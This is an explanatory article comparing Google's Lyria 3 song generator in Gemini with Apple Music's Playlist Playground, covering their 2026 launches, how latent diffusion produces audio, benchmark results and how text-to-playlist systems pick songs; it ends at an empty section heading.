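# Google's and Apple's AI music features of February 2026: Lyria 3 in Gemini and Playlist Playground in Apple Music

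## What Google and Apple announced in February 2026

Lyria 3 is an AI model that generates songs. On 18 February 2026 Google put it into Gemini, its AI assistant, where any adult with an account could describe a song in words and get back 30 seconds of new music. Two days earlier Apple had begun testing Playlist Playground, a feature of its subscription streaming service, Apple Music. Playlist Playground also takes a description in words, but it returns a list of existing songs from the Apple Music catalogue.

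Google launched Lyria 3 in Gemini for music generation, which means producing new audio from text, an image or some other input. Apple's Playlist Playground is for playlist generation, which means choosing and ordering existing recordings in response to a text prompt (the request the user types). Nothing Apple added to Apple Music that week makes new music. Much of the news coverage presented the two features as a single trend in AI music.

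If a user types "calm evening songs" into Playlist Playground, it returns a titled playlist of 25 existing songs, and the user can then pick a cover and a description, according to MacRumors' *Apple Music 'Playlist Playground' in iOS 26.4 Creates Playlists From Text Prompts*. The February version of Gemini instead generates a new recording from the prompt. *A new way to express yourself* (Yawili and Hamed Torres, 2026) describes a 30-second track, either instrumental or with sung lyrics, and a cover picture from Nano Banana, Google's image model. The user can download the track or send a friend a link to it.

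Apple's feature is generative only in a loose sense. It creates a new title and selection of songs, but the songs are existing recordings that listeners could already find by searching.

### Apple's beta, 16 February

Playlist Playground came out on a Monday in the first beta, or test version, of iOS 26.4, an update to the iPhone's operating system. 9to5Mac (2026) listed the build, 23E5207q, as available to developers and expected a public beta within several weeks, but Apple released one the next day. To try the feature in February, people still had to sign up for testing and install the beta operating system on a phone. The feature itself was also labeled a beta, according to iThinkDifferent's *iOS 26.4 beta adds AI Playlist Playground to Apple Music*.

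Testers found Playlist Playground by opening the Library in Apple Music and tapping the "+" button that starts a new playlist. Apple supplied some ready-made prompts, such as "morning coffee music", but users can enter any idea or mood. They can revise the playlist with a second prompt, and 9to5Mac noted that they can also add, remove and reorder songs by hand. They can share it on their Apple Music profile like any other playlist.

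Apple said little about how the software picks songs. Music Business Worldwide's *Apple Music’s iOS 26.4 beta introduces AI-powered playlist tool*, a trade report, linked the feature to Apple Intelligence, Apple's name for the AI models and functions in its operating systems. Apple's *macOS 26 release notes* describe the core of Apple Intelligence as an "on-device large language model", a text-producing model that runs on the user's own hardware. The evidence for the link was that the feature had an Apple Intelligence label and did not appear until certain models had finished downloading to the phone. This evidence looked conclusive in February but looks weaker now. After the general release of iOS 26.4, Engadget's *How to use Apple's Playlist Playground to make AI-generated mixes* told readers that they did not need an iPhone capable of running Apple Intelligence, but did need a US subscription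 to Apple Music and a device set to English.

Apple seems to have released Playlist Playground in beta without a press release. The music page of its newsroom has no entry between 9 February, about Bad Bunny's Super Bowl halftime show, and 10 June. Music Business Worldwide relied for its account on MacRumors and Macworld, two sites that follow Apple closely, so the public seems to have learned of the feature from people exploring the beta.

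Apple may have kept the announcement low-key because it was catching up. Amazon Music had introduced playlists from text prompts in April 2024, and Deezer, a French streaming service, did so in July 2024. Spotify followed in December 2025, after more than a year of testing. Apple Music already offered a version through a connection to ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. What Hi-Fi? headlined its story *iOS Beta update adds five new Apple Music features (inspired by Spotify)*, and a commenter on the MacRumors story thought the feature made sense because Spotify had one and YouTube Music had just added one.

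Apple had no counterpart to Lyria 3, but Google's streaming service, YouTube Music, had rolled out a counterpart to Playlist Playground, an AI playlist generator, the week before Apple's beta.

### Google's launch, 18 February

Google DeepMind, the company's AI research laboratory, develops the Lyria models, the first of which dates from 2023. Yawili and Hamed Torres, the product managers who announced Lyria 3, stressed that Gemini would now write lyrics from the prompt, so users no longer had to supply their own, and that users had more control over style, vocals and tempo. Users could also start from a photo or video instead of text. The examples were an R&B slow jam about a sock looking for its match, an afrobeat track for a mother about memories of her plantains, and a song about a dog on a hike.

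Yawili and Hamed Torres wrote that the goal was not "a musical masterpiece" but a fun way for people to express themselves. Google's *Create custom soundtracks with Lyria 3 in the Gemini app* (2026), a notice to business customers published the same day, suggested similar uses for the office and the classroom, such as turning a welcome email into a track or making background instrumentals for a presentation. Thirty seconds is enough for these uses, which are more like sending a greeting card than putting on a record and compete only slightly with Apple Music or Spotify. Google also offered Lyria 3 to people who make Shorts, YouTube's brief vertical videos, through a soundtrack tool named Dream Track.

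Google also called its feature a beta, but users didn't have to join a test programme or install trial software. Signed-in users aged 18 or over could open the tools menu in Gemini and choose "Create music". This applied to personal accounts and to accounts in Google Workspace, the company's package of office software, unless an employer's administrator had switched off Gemini's AI tools. The feature came to the desktop version first and to phones over the following days. It worked in eight languages: English, German, Spanish, French, Hindi, Japanese, Korean and Portuguese. Google added Arabic in beta a day later, according to its *Ramadan greetings, now customized using Lyria 3 & Nano Banana* (2026). SoundGuys' *Google adds Lyria 3 AI music generation to the Gemini app* (2026) reported a launch in "several territories", but Google's own notice, the better authority on this point, lists availability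 as global.

The main restriction was a daily quota of 10 tracks for free users and 20 to 100 for paying subscribers, depending on their plan, according to *Google Gemini, Apple add music-focused generative AI features*, a Bloomberg story reprinted in the Malaysian newspaper The Star. At 30 seconds a track, free users could make five minutes of music a day and subscribers up to 50 minutes.

The 30-second limit on Gemini's tracks at launch no longer applies. In March, Google announced a version that makes tracks of up to three minutes (*Lyria 3 Pro*). Since 4 September, the Gemini app has run a newer model, Lyria 3.5, and lets users choose between short and long tracks (McNeal, 2026, *Gemini hands Lyria 3.5 the mic*).

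Two startups, Suno and Udio, offered this before Google. Since at least 2024, they had been turning text prompts into complete songs with verses, choruses and vocals. In February 2026 their songs could last minutes, while Gemini's were limited to 30 seconds. The three largest record companies, Universal, Warner and Sony, sued both startups for copyright infringement in 2024. By the week of Google's launch, Warner had settled with Suno, and Warner and Universal had each reached an agreement with Udio.

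Google brought music generation to people who had not gone looking for it. People go to Suno to make a song, but someone who opens Gemini to rewrite an email may find the music button in the same menu as everything else. *Gemini's Music Generator*, an article from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, estimated that hundreds of millions of people across Gemini and YouTube could try the feature.

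In June, *iOS 27* (Srinivas, 2026) listed the operating system's additions to Apple Music: better lyrics tools, smoother automatic transitions between songs, interface changes and faster streaming. Unlike Google's Lyria 3, none of them generates music. Song generation came to Apple's Messages app in July, but Suno supplied it. *You can now generate songs in your iMessage chats* (Mangalam, 2026) describes an update to Suno's iPhone app that lets people make 30-second songs inside a chat from typed prompts, voice recordings or the messages themselves.

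### The story that joined them

Bloomberg covered both features in *Google Gemini, Apple Add Music-Focused Generative AI Features* (2026), timestamped 4:58 p.m. UTC on 18 February, the day of Google's launch. Its first sentence says that both companies are adding generative AI music features to their core consumer apps, and treats this as a sign that advanced AI tools are "moving into mainstream use".

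Other outlets repeated Bloomberg's framing. The Star ran Bloomberg's text at length, and Wu's *Google, Apple add music-focused generative AI features*, published by the Taiwanese technology outlet DIGITIMES Asia, opened with almost the same sentence. ChannelNews' *Apple And Google Add AI Music Tools as Streaming Race Heats Up* changed "core" apps to "flagship" ones and described the companies as streaming rivals, which is odd because only Apple's feature that week concerned a streaming service. Some writers did distinguish the two features. Wccftech's *Google Just Put Apple Music’s AI Shenanigans To Shame* correctly explained that Apple was using AI to make playlists, while Google's models were creating the tracks themselves.

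Bloomberg described the individual features correctly, explaining after the opening that Apple's tool assembles 25 songs and Google's creates audio. But the facts in the story cover where the companies put the features, what the limits are and what the companies stood to gain, so they don't support its claim about mainstream use. Google was competing with ChatGPT for users and wanted to show investors that its spending on AI could bring in revenue, so it gave subscribers larger quotas. Apple had fallen behind in AI and, by Bloomberg's account, might have to delay parts of its overhaul of Siri, its voice assistant. Those are good reasons for a company to ship a feature whether or not customers want it.

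The story has no figures on how many people had made a track or a playlist, or on whether they spent longer in either app, came back to it or subscribed because of it. Such figures could hardly have existed on 18 February, when Lyria 3 had only just gone live on the desktop, with the phone version still to come, and Playlist Playground was available only to people testing an operating system. The story does report a brief dip in Spotify's share price and a similar one in that of the radio company Sirius XM, but these reflect investors' fears rather than listeners' behaviour. On this evidence, Google had made a music generator easily available to ordinary users, and Apple was about to do the same with a playlist generator.

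Treating the two features as one also makes it harder to count AI-generated tracks later. When someone asks Gemini for a calm evening song, it generates a new track, even if nobody ever plays it again. Someone who makes a similar request in Apple Music and plays the result for an hour has used an AI feature, and may be a more engaged subscriber as a result, but has not created any AI-generated music.

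## How Lyria 3 generates a song in Gemini

When a user makes a song in Gemini, Lyria 3 produces the lyrics and audio. The Gemini app takes the request, converts any photo or video into words, gets a cover picture from Nano Banana and lets the user download or share the result. Google has published little about Lyria 3's internal design, but it has said the model uses latent diffusion, a method researchers have described in detail for more open models.

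### From the request to the lyrics

In a launch example from Google, a user gives Gemini photos of a dog named Duncan and gets a song about Duncan on a hike. *Lyria 3* (2026), Google DeepMind's model card (a short technical summary published with a model), lists text as the model's only input, so the photos must first be converted to text. According to *Gemini's Music Generator*, the app converts them and passes the text to Lyria 3. If so, anything in the photos that the text leaves out can't influence the song.

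Google's *Build with Lyria 3, our newest music generation model* describes a demonstration for developers that applies the same arrangement to video. Gemini 3 Flash, a general-purpose model, analyzes a video and writes a prompt for a soundtrack, and Lyria generates an instrumental from that prompt.

Google's *Generate music with Lyria 3*, the guide to the API (the interface through which developers' software can call the model), seems to contradict the model card because it allows up to 10 images alongside a text prompt. Both documents could be correct if another part of Google's service describes the images before the music model runs, though Google doesn't confirm this. The guide does mention a "prompt rewriter" that interprets the user's instructions, and developers can't see its intermediate steps. So even people who type their whole request may not control the exact words that reach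 the audio model.

Users can leave most musical decisions to Lyria 3. According to McHugh-Johnson's *6 tips for prompting Lyria 3 in the Gemini app* (2026), Lyria picks instruments to suit the genre if the user names none, so a prompt for 1950s jazz will probably produce saxophones and trumpets. Users can also add an '80s synthesizer to the jazz, ask for a baritone or a full choir, or have a quiet piano build into a loud chorus.

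Users who don't want Lyria to write the lyrics can ask for an instrumental or type their own lyrics after the label "Lyrics:". Words in parentheses become backing vocals. The lyrics are in the language of the prompt unless the user requests another.

The API returns the audio with text that contains the lyrics or an outline of the song's sections. Google says the model works out this structure before it generates any audio. An audio diffusion model can't write text, so Lyria 3 presumably also includes a language model, which would fit the model card's description of it as a "music generation system".

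### How latent diffusion produces the audio

Digital audio is a long list of numbers called samples, each of which records the height of the sound wave at one instant. Google's API guide gives the output of Lyria 3 as stereo at 44.1 kHz, which means 44,100 samples a second in each of two channels. A 30-second track therefore contains

$$30 \times 44{,}100 \times 2 = 2{,}646{,}000 \text{ samples.}$$

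The Decoder's *Google brings AI music generation to Gemini with Deepmind's Lyria 3* reported 48 kHz at launch, which would make the total 2,880,000. Either way, most of these numbers carry little musical information. One cycle of a low bass note at 55 Hz takes about 800 samples per channel, and the note may last for thousands more.

The model card describes Lyria 3 as latent diffusion "applied to temporal audio latents". Latent diffusion works on a compressed version of the audio, called a latent representation, and then expands the result into sound, instead of generating the samples directly. "Temporal" presumably means that the latents form a sequence in time, with each one representing a short slice of the track.

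#### Compression

Google hasn't disclosed how much Lyria 3 compresses audio, so the figures here come from another model and are only illustrative. *Stable Audio Open* (Evans, Parker and colleagues, 2024) describes a model from Stability AI that anyone can download. Its first part is an autoencoder, which consists of a neural network that compresses audio (the encoder) and another that reconstructs it (the decoder). The encoder turns each second of stereo sound into about 21.5 frames of 64 numbers each. Thirty seconds of music becomes 646 frames, or about 41,300 numbers, which is 64 times fewer than the number of samples in the original audio.

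The sequence shrinks even more, from 1,323,000 moments to 646. This matters because the network that generates the music is a transformer, which compares every position in the sequence with every other, so doubling the sequence's length quadruples the number of comparisons.

The developers train the encoder and decoder together to reconstruct the original recording as closely as possible. They measure closeness mainly by comparing the frequencies in the reconstruction and the original. They also train another network to distinguish reconstructions from real audio, and train the autoencoder to make that harder. The reconstruction always loses some detail, which limits the sound quality of everything the full system generates.

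Designers can compress audio in different ways. In *Stable Audio 3*, Evans, Parker and colleagues (2026) halved the number of frames to about 10.8 a second but put 256 numbers in each. Thirty seconds of audio then takes 323 frames and about 82,700 numbers, which is twice as much data. They also trained these latents to carry musical information, such as which pitches are sounding. Lyria 3's latents may resemble either design or neither.

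#### Training by adding noise

Once the encoder is ready, training the diffusion model starts from real recordings. The encoder converts a recording into latents, $z$. The training program then mixes in random noise, $\varepsilon$:

$$z_t = \alpha_t z + \sigma_t \varepsilon, \qquad \alpha_t^2 + \sigma_t^2 = 1.$$

The value $t$ sets how noisy the mixture is. At $t=0$ it is all music ($\alpha_t=1$, $\sigma_t=0$), and at $t=1$ it is all noise. The network receives the mixture, the value of $t$ and a text caption $c$ for the recording, and it has to predict the noise. In its standard form, the training objective is to make this quantity as small as possible:

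$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z,c,\varepsilon,t}\left[\lVert \varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) \rVert^2\right].$$

Here $\varepsilon_\theta$ is the noise the network predicts, and $\theta$ represents the network's adjustable numbers. The formula averages the squared difference between the real and predicted noise over many recordings and noise levels.

Suppose one number in the latents is 0.8, the noise drawn for it is −0.5, and the mixing weights are $\alpha_t=0.6$ and $\sigma_t=0.8$. The mixture is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × (−0.5) = 0.08. If the network correctly predicts −0.5, subtracting 0.8 × (−0.5) from the mixture and dividing by 0.6 gives back 0.8. If it predicts −0.4, the result is about 0.67, and training adjusts the network to reduce the error. The noise can't be determined from the mixture alone, so the network can predict it well only by learning the regularities of music, such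 as how a drum pattern continues or what usually accompanies the caption "acoustic guitar ballad".

Newer systems often change what the network learns to predict. Stable Audio Open's network predicts a combination of the noise and the clean latents. Stable Audio 3 starts with flow matching, in which the network predicts the direction from noise to data. Google hasn't specified which objective Lyria 3 uses.

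#### Following the prompt

The captions later allow a user to steer the model with words. In Stable Audio Open, a separate network turns each caption into lists of numbers. The main network can use these numbers when it processes each frame of audio, through a mechanism called cross-attention, so the caption affects its prediction for the recording during training.

Evans and colleagues built Stable Audio Open's captions by joining random selections of the information attached to each recording, such as its genre, year and title. As a result, users can specify some properties and leave out others. Google DeepMind's captions describe the training audio "at different levels of detail", which probably also helps its model handle both a three-word request and a paragraph describing the bassline.

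#### From noise to sound

To generate a new song, the model has no recording to start from. It begins with latents that are pure noise, predicts the noise in them, removes a little, and repeats. Stable Audio Open does this 100 times. At each step it makes one prediction with the prompt and another without it (written $\varnothing$), and then exaggerates the difference:

$$\hat{\varepsilon} = \varepsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing) + w\left[\varepsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c) - \varepsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)\right].$$

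This is called classifier-free guidance. With $w=1$, the model uses the prediction made with the prompt. Stable Audio Open uses $w=7$, which makes the music follow the description more closely but usually reduces variety.

Each diffusion step updates all the frames, so the beginning and end of the clip develop together. Autoregressive models, the other main family of music generators, produce the audio from start to finish. Diffusion needs many passes over the whole clip, but these can be fast. Stable Audio Open completes 20 steps a second on an H100, a high-end AI chip, so 100 steps take about five seconds. Stable Audio 3, which had extra training to reduce the number of steps, can generate more than six minutes of audio in under two seconds on a newer chip.

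Finally, the decoder expands the finished latents into a waveform. Because the process starts from random noise, the same prompt can produce a different song each time, as Google warns developers.

Stable Audio Open can't produce intelligible vocals, so it is a poor guide to how Lyria 3 generates singing. Lyria 3 has to fit the syllables of its lyrics to a melody and rhythm, and Google hasn't explained how the model does this.

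By this stage, Duncan's song is audio with SynthID, Google's inaudible watermark. The app adds the cover, and the user can download the track as an MP3 or as an MP4 video that shows the cover.

### What Google has disclosed about training

Google DeepMind removed duplicates from Lyria 3's training recordings and filtered them for quality and safety, but the model card doesn't give the number of recordings or the size of the model. By contrast, Evans and colleagues reported that they trained Stable Audio Open on 486,492 recordings totaling 7,300 hours, and that its diffusion network has about 1.06 billion parameters.

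Removing duplicates makes a model less likely to memorize and reproduce a recording. Evans and colleagues tested for memorization by finding the generated clips most similar to the training data, including clips generated from the prompts of duplicated recordings, and listening to them. They found no copies of music. Google DeepMind doesn't report such a test in Lyria 3's model card.

The card also mentions two kinds of training that usually follow the main phase. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on selected examples. In reinforcement learning, they adjust it to produce more of the outputs that score well, in this case based on "human and critic feedback". The critic is presumably another model that rates the music.

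*Gemini's Music Generator* presents these as phases in building Lyria 3, but Google DeepMind's model card lists them under risks and mitigations, next to its safety filters. The card doesn't give enough detail to tell whether they made the songs better or mainly made harmful lyrics less likely.

Even less is public about how Google trained Lyria 3.5, the model in Gemini since September. The card nominally covers later versions of Lyria 3, but Google last updated it in March, four months before releasing 3.5. Music Business Worldwide's *Watch out, Suno* noted that Google didn't say in its announcement how it had trained the model.

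### From 30 seconds to three minutes

At 120 beats per minute, with four beats to a bar, 30 seconds of music lasts 15 bars, one too few for an eight-bar verse and an eight-bar chorus. Three minutes lasts 90 bars, which is enough for a whole pop song, but its sections then have to fit together. Listeners expect the second chorus to repeat the tune and words of the first, and a bridge to change both before the chorus returns.

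Longer songs also take more computation. Three minutes of stereo audio contains 15,876,000 samples. Stable Audio Open's rate of compression would reduce these to 3,876 frames, six times as many as for 30 seconds, with 36 times as many comparisons between frames. Stable Audio Open generates at most 47 seconds of audio.

Google offers developers separate models for short and long tracks. Its guides to Lyria 3 and Google's *Generate music with Lyria 3.5* give these specifications:

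| Model | Length | File format in the API | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyria 3 Clip | Always 30 seconds | MP3 | Short clips, loops and previews |
| Lyria 3 Pro | Up to about 3 minutes | MP3 or WAV | Full songs with verses, choruses and bridges |
| Lyria 3.5 | Up to about 3 minutes | MP3 or WAV | Full songs, as a replacement for 3 Pro |

With the longer models, users can mark the sections of their lyrics with tags such as [Verse] and [Chorus], or attach instructions to particular times. One of Google's examples describes a one-minute song that opens with a soft beat and the crackle of a record, adds electric piano and vocals at 10 seconds, brings in the full band at 30 seconds, and ends with the piano alone. AI Studio, Google's website for trying out its models, also has a Composer mode, in which users set the timing and intensity of each section.

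These controls suggest that Lyria handles long songs partly by planning them in words. The system first outlines the sections, and the audio model can then follow that outline. Google describes this process for both models but hasn't published an experiment showing how much the outline contributes compared with other factors, such as training on longer recordings.

Length is also a technical problem because diffusion models have usually worked on sequences of a fixed size. Stable Audio Open always generates 47 seconds of audio, so a shorter sound ends in silence that has to be trimmed off. This becomes wasteful when the maximum is several minutes, so Stable Audio 3 adjusts the number of frames to the requested length.

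Lyria 3 Pro accepted a target length in the prompt, and Google lists finer control over length and tempo among the improvements in Lyria 3.5. Google DeepMind's *Lyria* advertises tracks ranging from 60-second clips to three-minute songs. The Gemini app also offers some choices in menus. According to Google's *Lyria 3.5*, a page for Gemini users, people can select a genre, choose between vocals and an instrumental, or start from a template and change the details.

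#### Why a song is hard to revise

Generation in the API is a "single-turn process", meaning that each prompt produces one new track and can't edit an earlier one. A developer who likes a song but wants quieter drums has to change the prompt and generate again. Results vary between calls, so the new track may have a different melody as well as quieter drums.

Google advises developers to test ideas with the faster Clip model before generating a full song. This helps them improve the prompt, but it doesn't let them keep a good clip and extend it.

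Latent diffusion doesn't require this restriction. Stable Audio 3 supports inpainting: the user supplies a recording and marks the part to replace, and the model generates new audio for that part and keeps the rest. If the marked part comes after the end of the recording, the model continues the music.

Google now offers something similar outside the API. The Decoder's *Google's Lyria 3.5 music model now lets users edit individual track sections* describes Selective Section Painting, a tool in Google Flow Music, the company's song-making platform. The tool lets users change one part of a track or develop a short melody into a full song without starting over.

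### How good the music is

The model card describes tests by both people and software. Google DeepMind worked with music experts to assess musical quality, vocals, audio fidelity (how clean and clear the recording sounds) and prompt adherence (how well the song follows the request). The model card reports that Lyria 3 has significantly better fidelity than Lyria 2 and follows prompts more accurately in songs with lyrics.

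The card gives no scores for either claim and no results for musical quality or vocals. Yawili and Hamed Torres went further in their launch announcement, promising "more realistic and musically complex tracks", but they gave no measurements either.

Musical quality is hard to measure because a request rarely has one right answer. Software can check whether a song runs at 120 beats per minute, but not whether it sounds nostalgic or has a good chorus. Three of Lyria's developers discussed evaluation in *Inside Lyria 3, Google's music generation model*, an episode of the company's podcast Google AI: Release Notes. The episode's summary mentions the difficulty of prompt adherence in music and the importance of "vibe" when people judge the results, and one chapter is about taste and expertise.

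*Music Arena* (Kim, Chi and colleagues, 2025) calls listening studies the gold standard for judging music generators, but says they are expensive, and hard to compare because their procedures may differ.

#### An automated comparison

Adorni, Papandrea and colleagues (2026), in *TTM-Bench*, compared 13 music generators without using listeners. They took 100 commercially released songs, used software to extract descriptions of them, and had a language model turn these into prompts suited to each generator. Each generator then made 20 tracks per song, 30 seconds long, for a total of 26,000. The researchers removed any vocals and scored how well the instrumental part matched the intended music:

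$$\text{score} = 0.40\,SA + 0.35\,GA + 0.25\,DA.$$

$SA$ measures how well the sound matches the words of the prompt, according to a model trained on pairs of audio and text. $GA$ compares the genre with that of the original song, and $DA$ compares the tempo and tone color.

Lyria 3 scored 0.634 and Lyria 2 scored 0.585. About two-thirds of the improvement came from the match with the prompt, where the score rose from 0.380 to 0.460. This supports Google's claim that the new model follows instructions better, though Google made that claim about songs with lyrics and this test covered only instrumentals. Lyria 3 was also faster, taking 11.6 seconds on average to generate a 30-second track through fal.ai, a company that hosts AI models, compared with 36.4 seconds for Lyria 2. These times include any waiting and network delays.

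Lyria 3 scored about as well as two commercial models from Stability AI, Stable Audio 2.5 (0.634) and Stable Audio 3 (0.631). The differences among the three were too small to be reliable across different selections of songs. The score is also a poor guide to whether anyone would enjoy the music, since a dull track with the right genre and tempo can score well. Adorni and colleagues call for checking their weights against human judgments.

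#### What listeners preferred

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis does use listeners. As Artificial Analysis' *Music Generation Benchmarking Methodology* explains, evaluators hear two tracks made from the same prompt, without knowing which model made which, and choose the one they prefer. The firm sets the tracks to a similar loudness so that the louder one has no advantage. It then converts the votes into ratings like the Elo scores of chess players. On the usual Elo scale, a model with a lead of $d$ points should win a share of direct comparisons equal to

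$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}.$$

In late 2026, Suno v6 led Artificial Analysis' ranking for songs with vocals, *AA-Music-Vocal v1.1*, with 1144 points. Lyria 3.5 came fifth with 1051, behind two Suno models and two Mureka models. By the formula above, evaluators would prefer Suno v6 to Lyria 3.5 about 63% of the time.

Lyria 3 Pro scored 1048 points, three fewer than its successor, Lyria 3.5, with a margin of error of 18 points for each. Google had advertised better lyrics and more expressive vocals in Lyria 3.5. The test included both, since each model had to write its own lyrics, but the evaluators showed no measurable preference for the newer model.

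Artificial Analysis' earlier *Instrumental Leaderboard*, based on public votes, fixes Lyria 2's score at 1000 and puts Lyria 3 Pro at 1102 and Lyria 3.5 at 1085. (These scores aren't comparable with those for vocals, because the two rankings use different reference models.) By this measure, listeners would choose 3 Pro over Lyria 2 about 64% of the time, which is the best independent evidence that Google's music generation improved from Lyria 2 to Lyria 3. Again, Lyria 3.5 shows no gain over 3 Pro, and it may be slightly worse at instrumentals.

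The vocals ranking doesn't include Lyria 2, so it isn't evidence that the singing improved. It also leaves out the 30-second model that Gemini users received in February. The current tests request tracks of about three minutes, but evaluators may vote after listening to 10 seconds of each, so they may not hear the first chorus or whether the second repeats its tune.

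## How Apple's Playlist Playground selects existing songs

Apple released Playlist Playground to the public in March 2026 with iOS 26.4. It only has to pick 25 recordings from a very large catalogue and order them, while Lyria 3 has to produce millions of audio samples for each song.

### From a prompt to a saved playlist

The user starts a new playlist in Apple Music and types into a field labeled "What do you want to hear?" Apple suggests entering a mood, genre, activity or era. In a demonstration recorded in TWiT's *Hands-On Apple 231 transcript*, Mikah Sargent asked for "golden oldies with Motown vibes". The playlist opened with "Ain't No Mountain High Enough" and "Please Mr. Postman", and its description included the phrase "timeless oldies hits". Sargent hadn't typed a title, so the software supplied "Motown Oldies Ain't No Mountain High Enough".

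Apple users could already ask Siri for dinner music. According to Sargent, Siri would look for an existing playlist with matching keywords or play songs based on the user's past listening. Playlist Playground instead makes a new playlist for each request.

Users can then revise the list with more prompts. Cult of Mac's *Make an Apple Music playlist automatically with Playlist Playground* suggests "add more sad songs" or "make it peppier". Engadget noted that prompts can also refer to metadata, the information stored with each recording, so a user can ask the software to remove every song released before 2016. Users can also press buttons to add more songs or replace the whole selection, and tap a track's artwork to hear a sample.

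Playlist Playground doesn't always treat a deletion as a sign that the user dislikes a song. In one demonstration, Sargent asked for upbeat, familiar cleaning songs and deleted several of the 25 results, including songs by Meghan Trainor and the Jonas Brothers. When Sargent tapped the button for more songs, the list grew to 31, and both of those deleted songs came back.

After saving the playlist, the user can download it, play it from an Apple Watch or invite friends to add songs, as with any other Apple Music playlist.

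### Who can use it, and where the model runs

iOS 27 didn't make the feature more widely available. Apple's *iPhone User Guide* for that version still calls it a beta and restricts it to subscribers in the United States who are at least 13, with prompts in English. BGR's *5 New Apple Music Features Coming In iOS 27* also noted the US restriction, and added that the new AI version of Siri couldn't do the same job. Users need an internet connection and must turn on Sync Library, the setting that keeps their music collection the same on all their devices. Apple gives instructions for iPhones, iPads and Android devices, but its steps for making playlists on a Mac or Windows computer don't mention Playlist Playground.

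Cult of Mac contradicted Engadget on the hardware requirements, saying the feature needs a device that supports Apple Intelligence. That would limit it to the iPhone 15 Pro, the iPhone 16 and later models.

Apple's own pages show that Engadget is right. Apple gives the same steps for Android phones, which don't have Apple Intelligence. The iPhone User Guide covers models as old as the iPhone 11 and lists no hardware requirement for Playlist Playground. Apple's release notes, *About iOS 26 Updates*, list the feature under Apple Music without mentioning Apple Intelligence, although they mention it for other features, such as order tracking in the Wallet app.

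Confusion about whether Playlist Playground needs Apple Intelligence probably began on the first day of the beta. Miller's *iOS 26.4 beta adds new ‘Playlist Playground’ AI feature for Apple Music* told testers who couldn't find the feature to check whether Apple Intelligence models were still downloading. But TechRadar's *Apple Music is getting two upgrades that Spotify has had for ages* soon reported that testers had it working on phones without Apple Intelligence, including an iPhone 13 Pro, so some testers may have waited for an unrelated download. MacRumors recommended restarting the device or the app if the feature was missing.

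The model that interprets the prompts almost certainly runs on servers, since the feature works on Android and on old iPhones. Engadget's description of the feature as part of the Apple Music service supports this. The feature also needs an internet connection, but that is weaker evidence because the catalogue is online anyway. Apple's Photos app has a similar arrangement. When someone describes a "memory movie" for it to make, Apple may send information about the prompt to Apple Music, which selects the soundtrack. Apple hasn't named the model behind Playlist Playground or said whether it developed it in-house.

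### How text-to-playlist systems generally work

Apple hasn't published its method for choosing songs, and its Apple Music privacy notice, last updated on 30 March 2026, gives only an outline. Apple processes the user's description "to understand the mood, genre, or theme" and combines this with their listening history and other usage data. Engadget reported that the feature also uses data on what is trending. The steps below describe text-to-playlist systems in general, and Apple's system may differ.

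#### Interpreting the prompt

First, a language model usually turns the request into instructions that a search system can use. For example, it might turn "Calm evening songs, nothing before 2016" into a mood, a tempo range and a release year of 2016 or later.

If Playlist Playground misinterprets a prompt, it can return the wrong songs even when the search works perfectly. Cult of Mac warned that a request for "new romantic music" might produce recently recorded love songs instead of New Romantic music, a British pop style of the late 1970s and early 1980s. Saying in the prompt that New Romantic is a British genre fixes this.

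#### Finding candidates

The system then narrows the catalogue to perhaps a few hundred candidates. Metadata is best for strict requirements, such as a year, an artist or a language, but the records can be inaccurate. A 1975 hit on a 2020 compilation may be dated 2020, so a filter for songs from before 2016 could miss it.

Metadata is less useful for requests such as "music for a rainy afternoon", because few recordings have a label for that. For these, systems commonly use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text or the character of a song. Developers train the embeddings so that a description and the songs that fit it have similar numbers. The training data can include the audio, written descriptions, and records of which songs people put in the same playlists. A common measure of similarity between a prompt $q$ and a song $s$ is the cosine of the angle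 between them:

$$\text{sim}(q,s) = \frac{q \cdot s}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert s \rVert}.$$

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the prompt is (0.8, 0.6), one song is (0.6, 0.8) and another is (0.96, −0.28). All three have a length of 1, so the similarity between the prompt and a song is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers. The first song scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 and the second scores 0.768 − 0.168 = 0.60, so the first is the better match.

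Apple has a search model for Apple Music that it fine-tunes on users' combined search queries. Apple hasn't said whether Playlist Playground uses this model.

Another approach is to have a language model name songs, which the system then looks up in the catalogue. This uses what the model has learned from text about music, such as which songs appeared in a certain film. But the model may name songs that don't exist, and it will have learned much more about famous recordings than obscure ones. Researchers have also trained language models to produce catalogue codes instead of titles, which makes it easier to ensure that every result is a real track.

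#### Ranking by taste

Hundreds of songs may fit a prompt, so the system has to rank them. A simple score could combine how well a song matches the prompt ($m$), how well it fits the user's taste ($t$) and how popular it is ($p$):

$$\text{score} = 0.5\,m + 0.3\,t + 0.2\,p.$$

The weights here are invented. Suppose an obscure song has a match of 0.96, a taste score of 0.5 and a popularity of 0.1, for a total of 0.65. A hit with a match of 0.80, the same taste score and a popularity of 0.9 totals 0.73 and ranks higher. Without the popularity term, the obscure song would rank higher, with 0.63 to the hit's 0.55.

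In *How to use Playlist Playground to build Apple Music playlists in seconds*, Orr (2026) found that the feature quickly made coherent playlists but often favored well-known tracks, and that users might need more specific prompts for a carefully curated mix. A popularity term in the score could explain the preference for well-known tracks. Popularity can also affect the results without such a term, because services have more listening data about hits.

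But the evidence for this bias is thin. Some of Apple's suggested prompts are for famous songs, including "Songs from the '90s everyone knows", shown in a screenshot in iDrop News' *Apple Music Just Got a Huge AI Upgrade in iOS 26.4*. Sargent's cleaning playlist was full of hits, but Sargent had asked for familiar songs. Cult of Mac called the results "somewhat hit or miss", but found that they generally included a wide variety of artists and albums. A proper test would run the same neutral prompts on many accounts and compare the popularity of the chosen songs with that of other songs that fit equally well.

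#### Putting the songs in order

Finally, a system may limit the number of songs by one artist and order the list so that neighboring songs go well together. Sargent thought that Playlist Playground ordered songs this way, because it inserted new ones throughout the list instead of adding them at the end. That is a reasonable guess, but songs inserted at random would also be spread throughout the list. Apple's descriptions of the feature mention personalization but not song order.

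### How Spotify and YouTube Music compare

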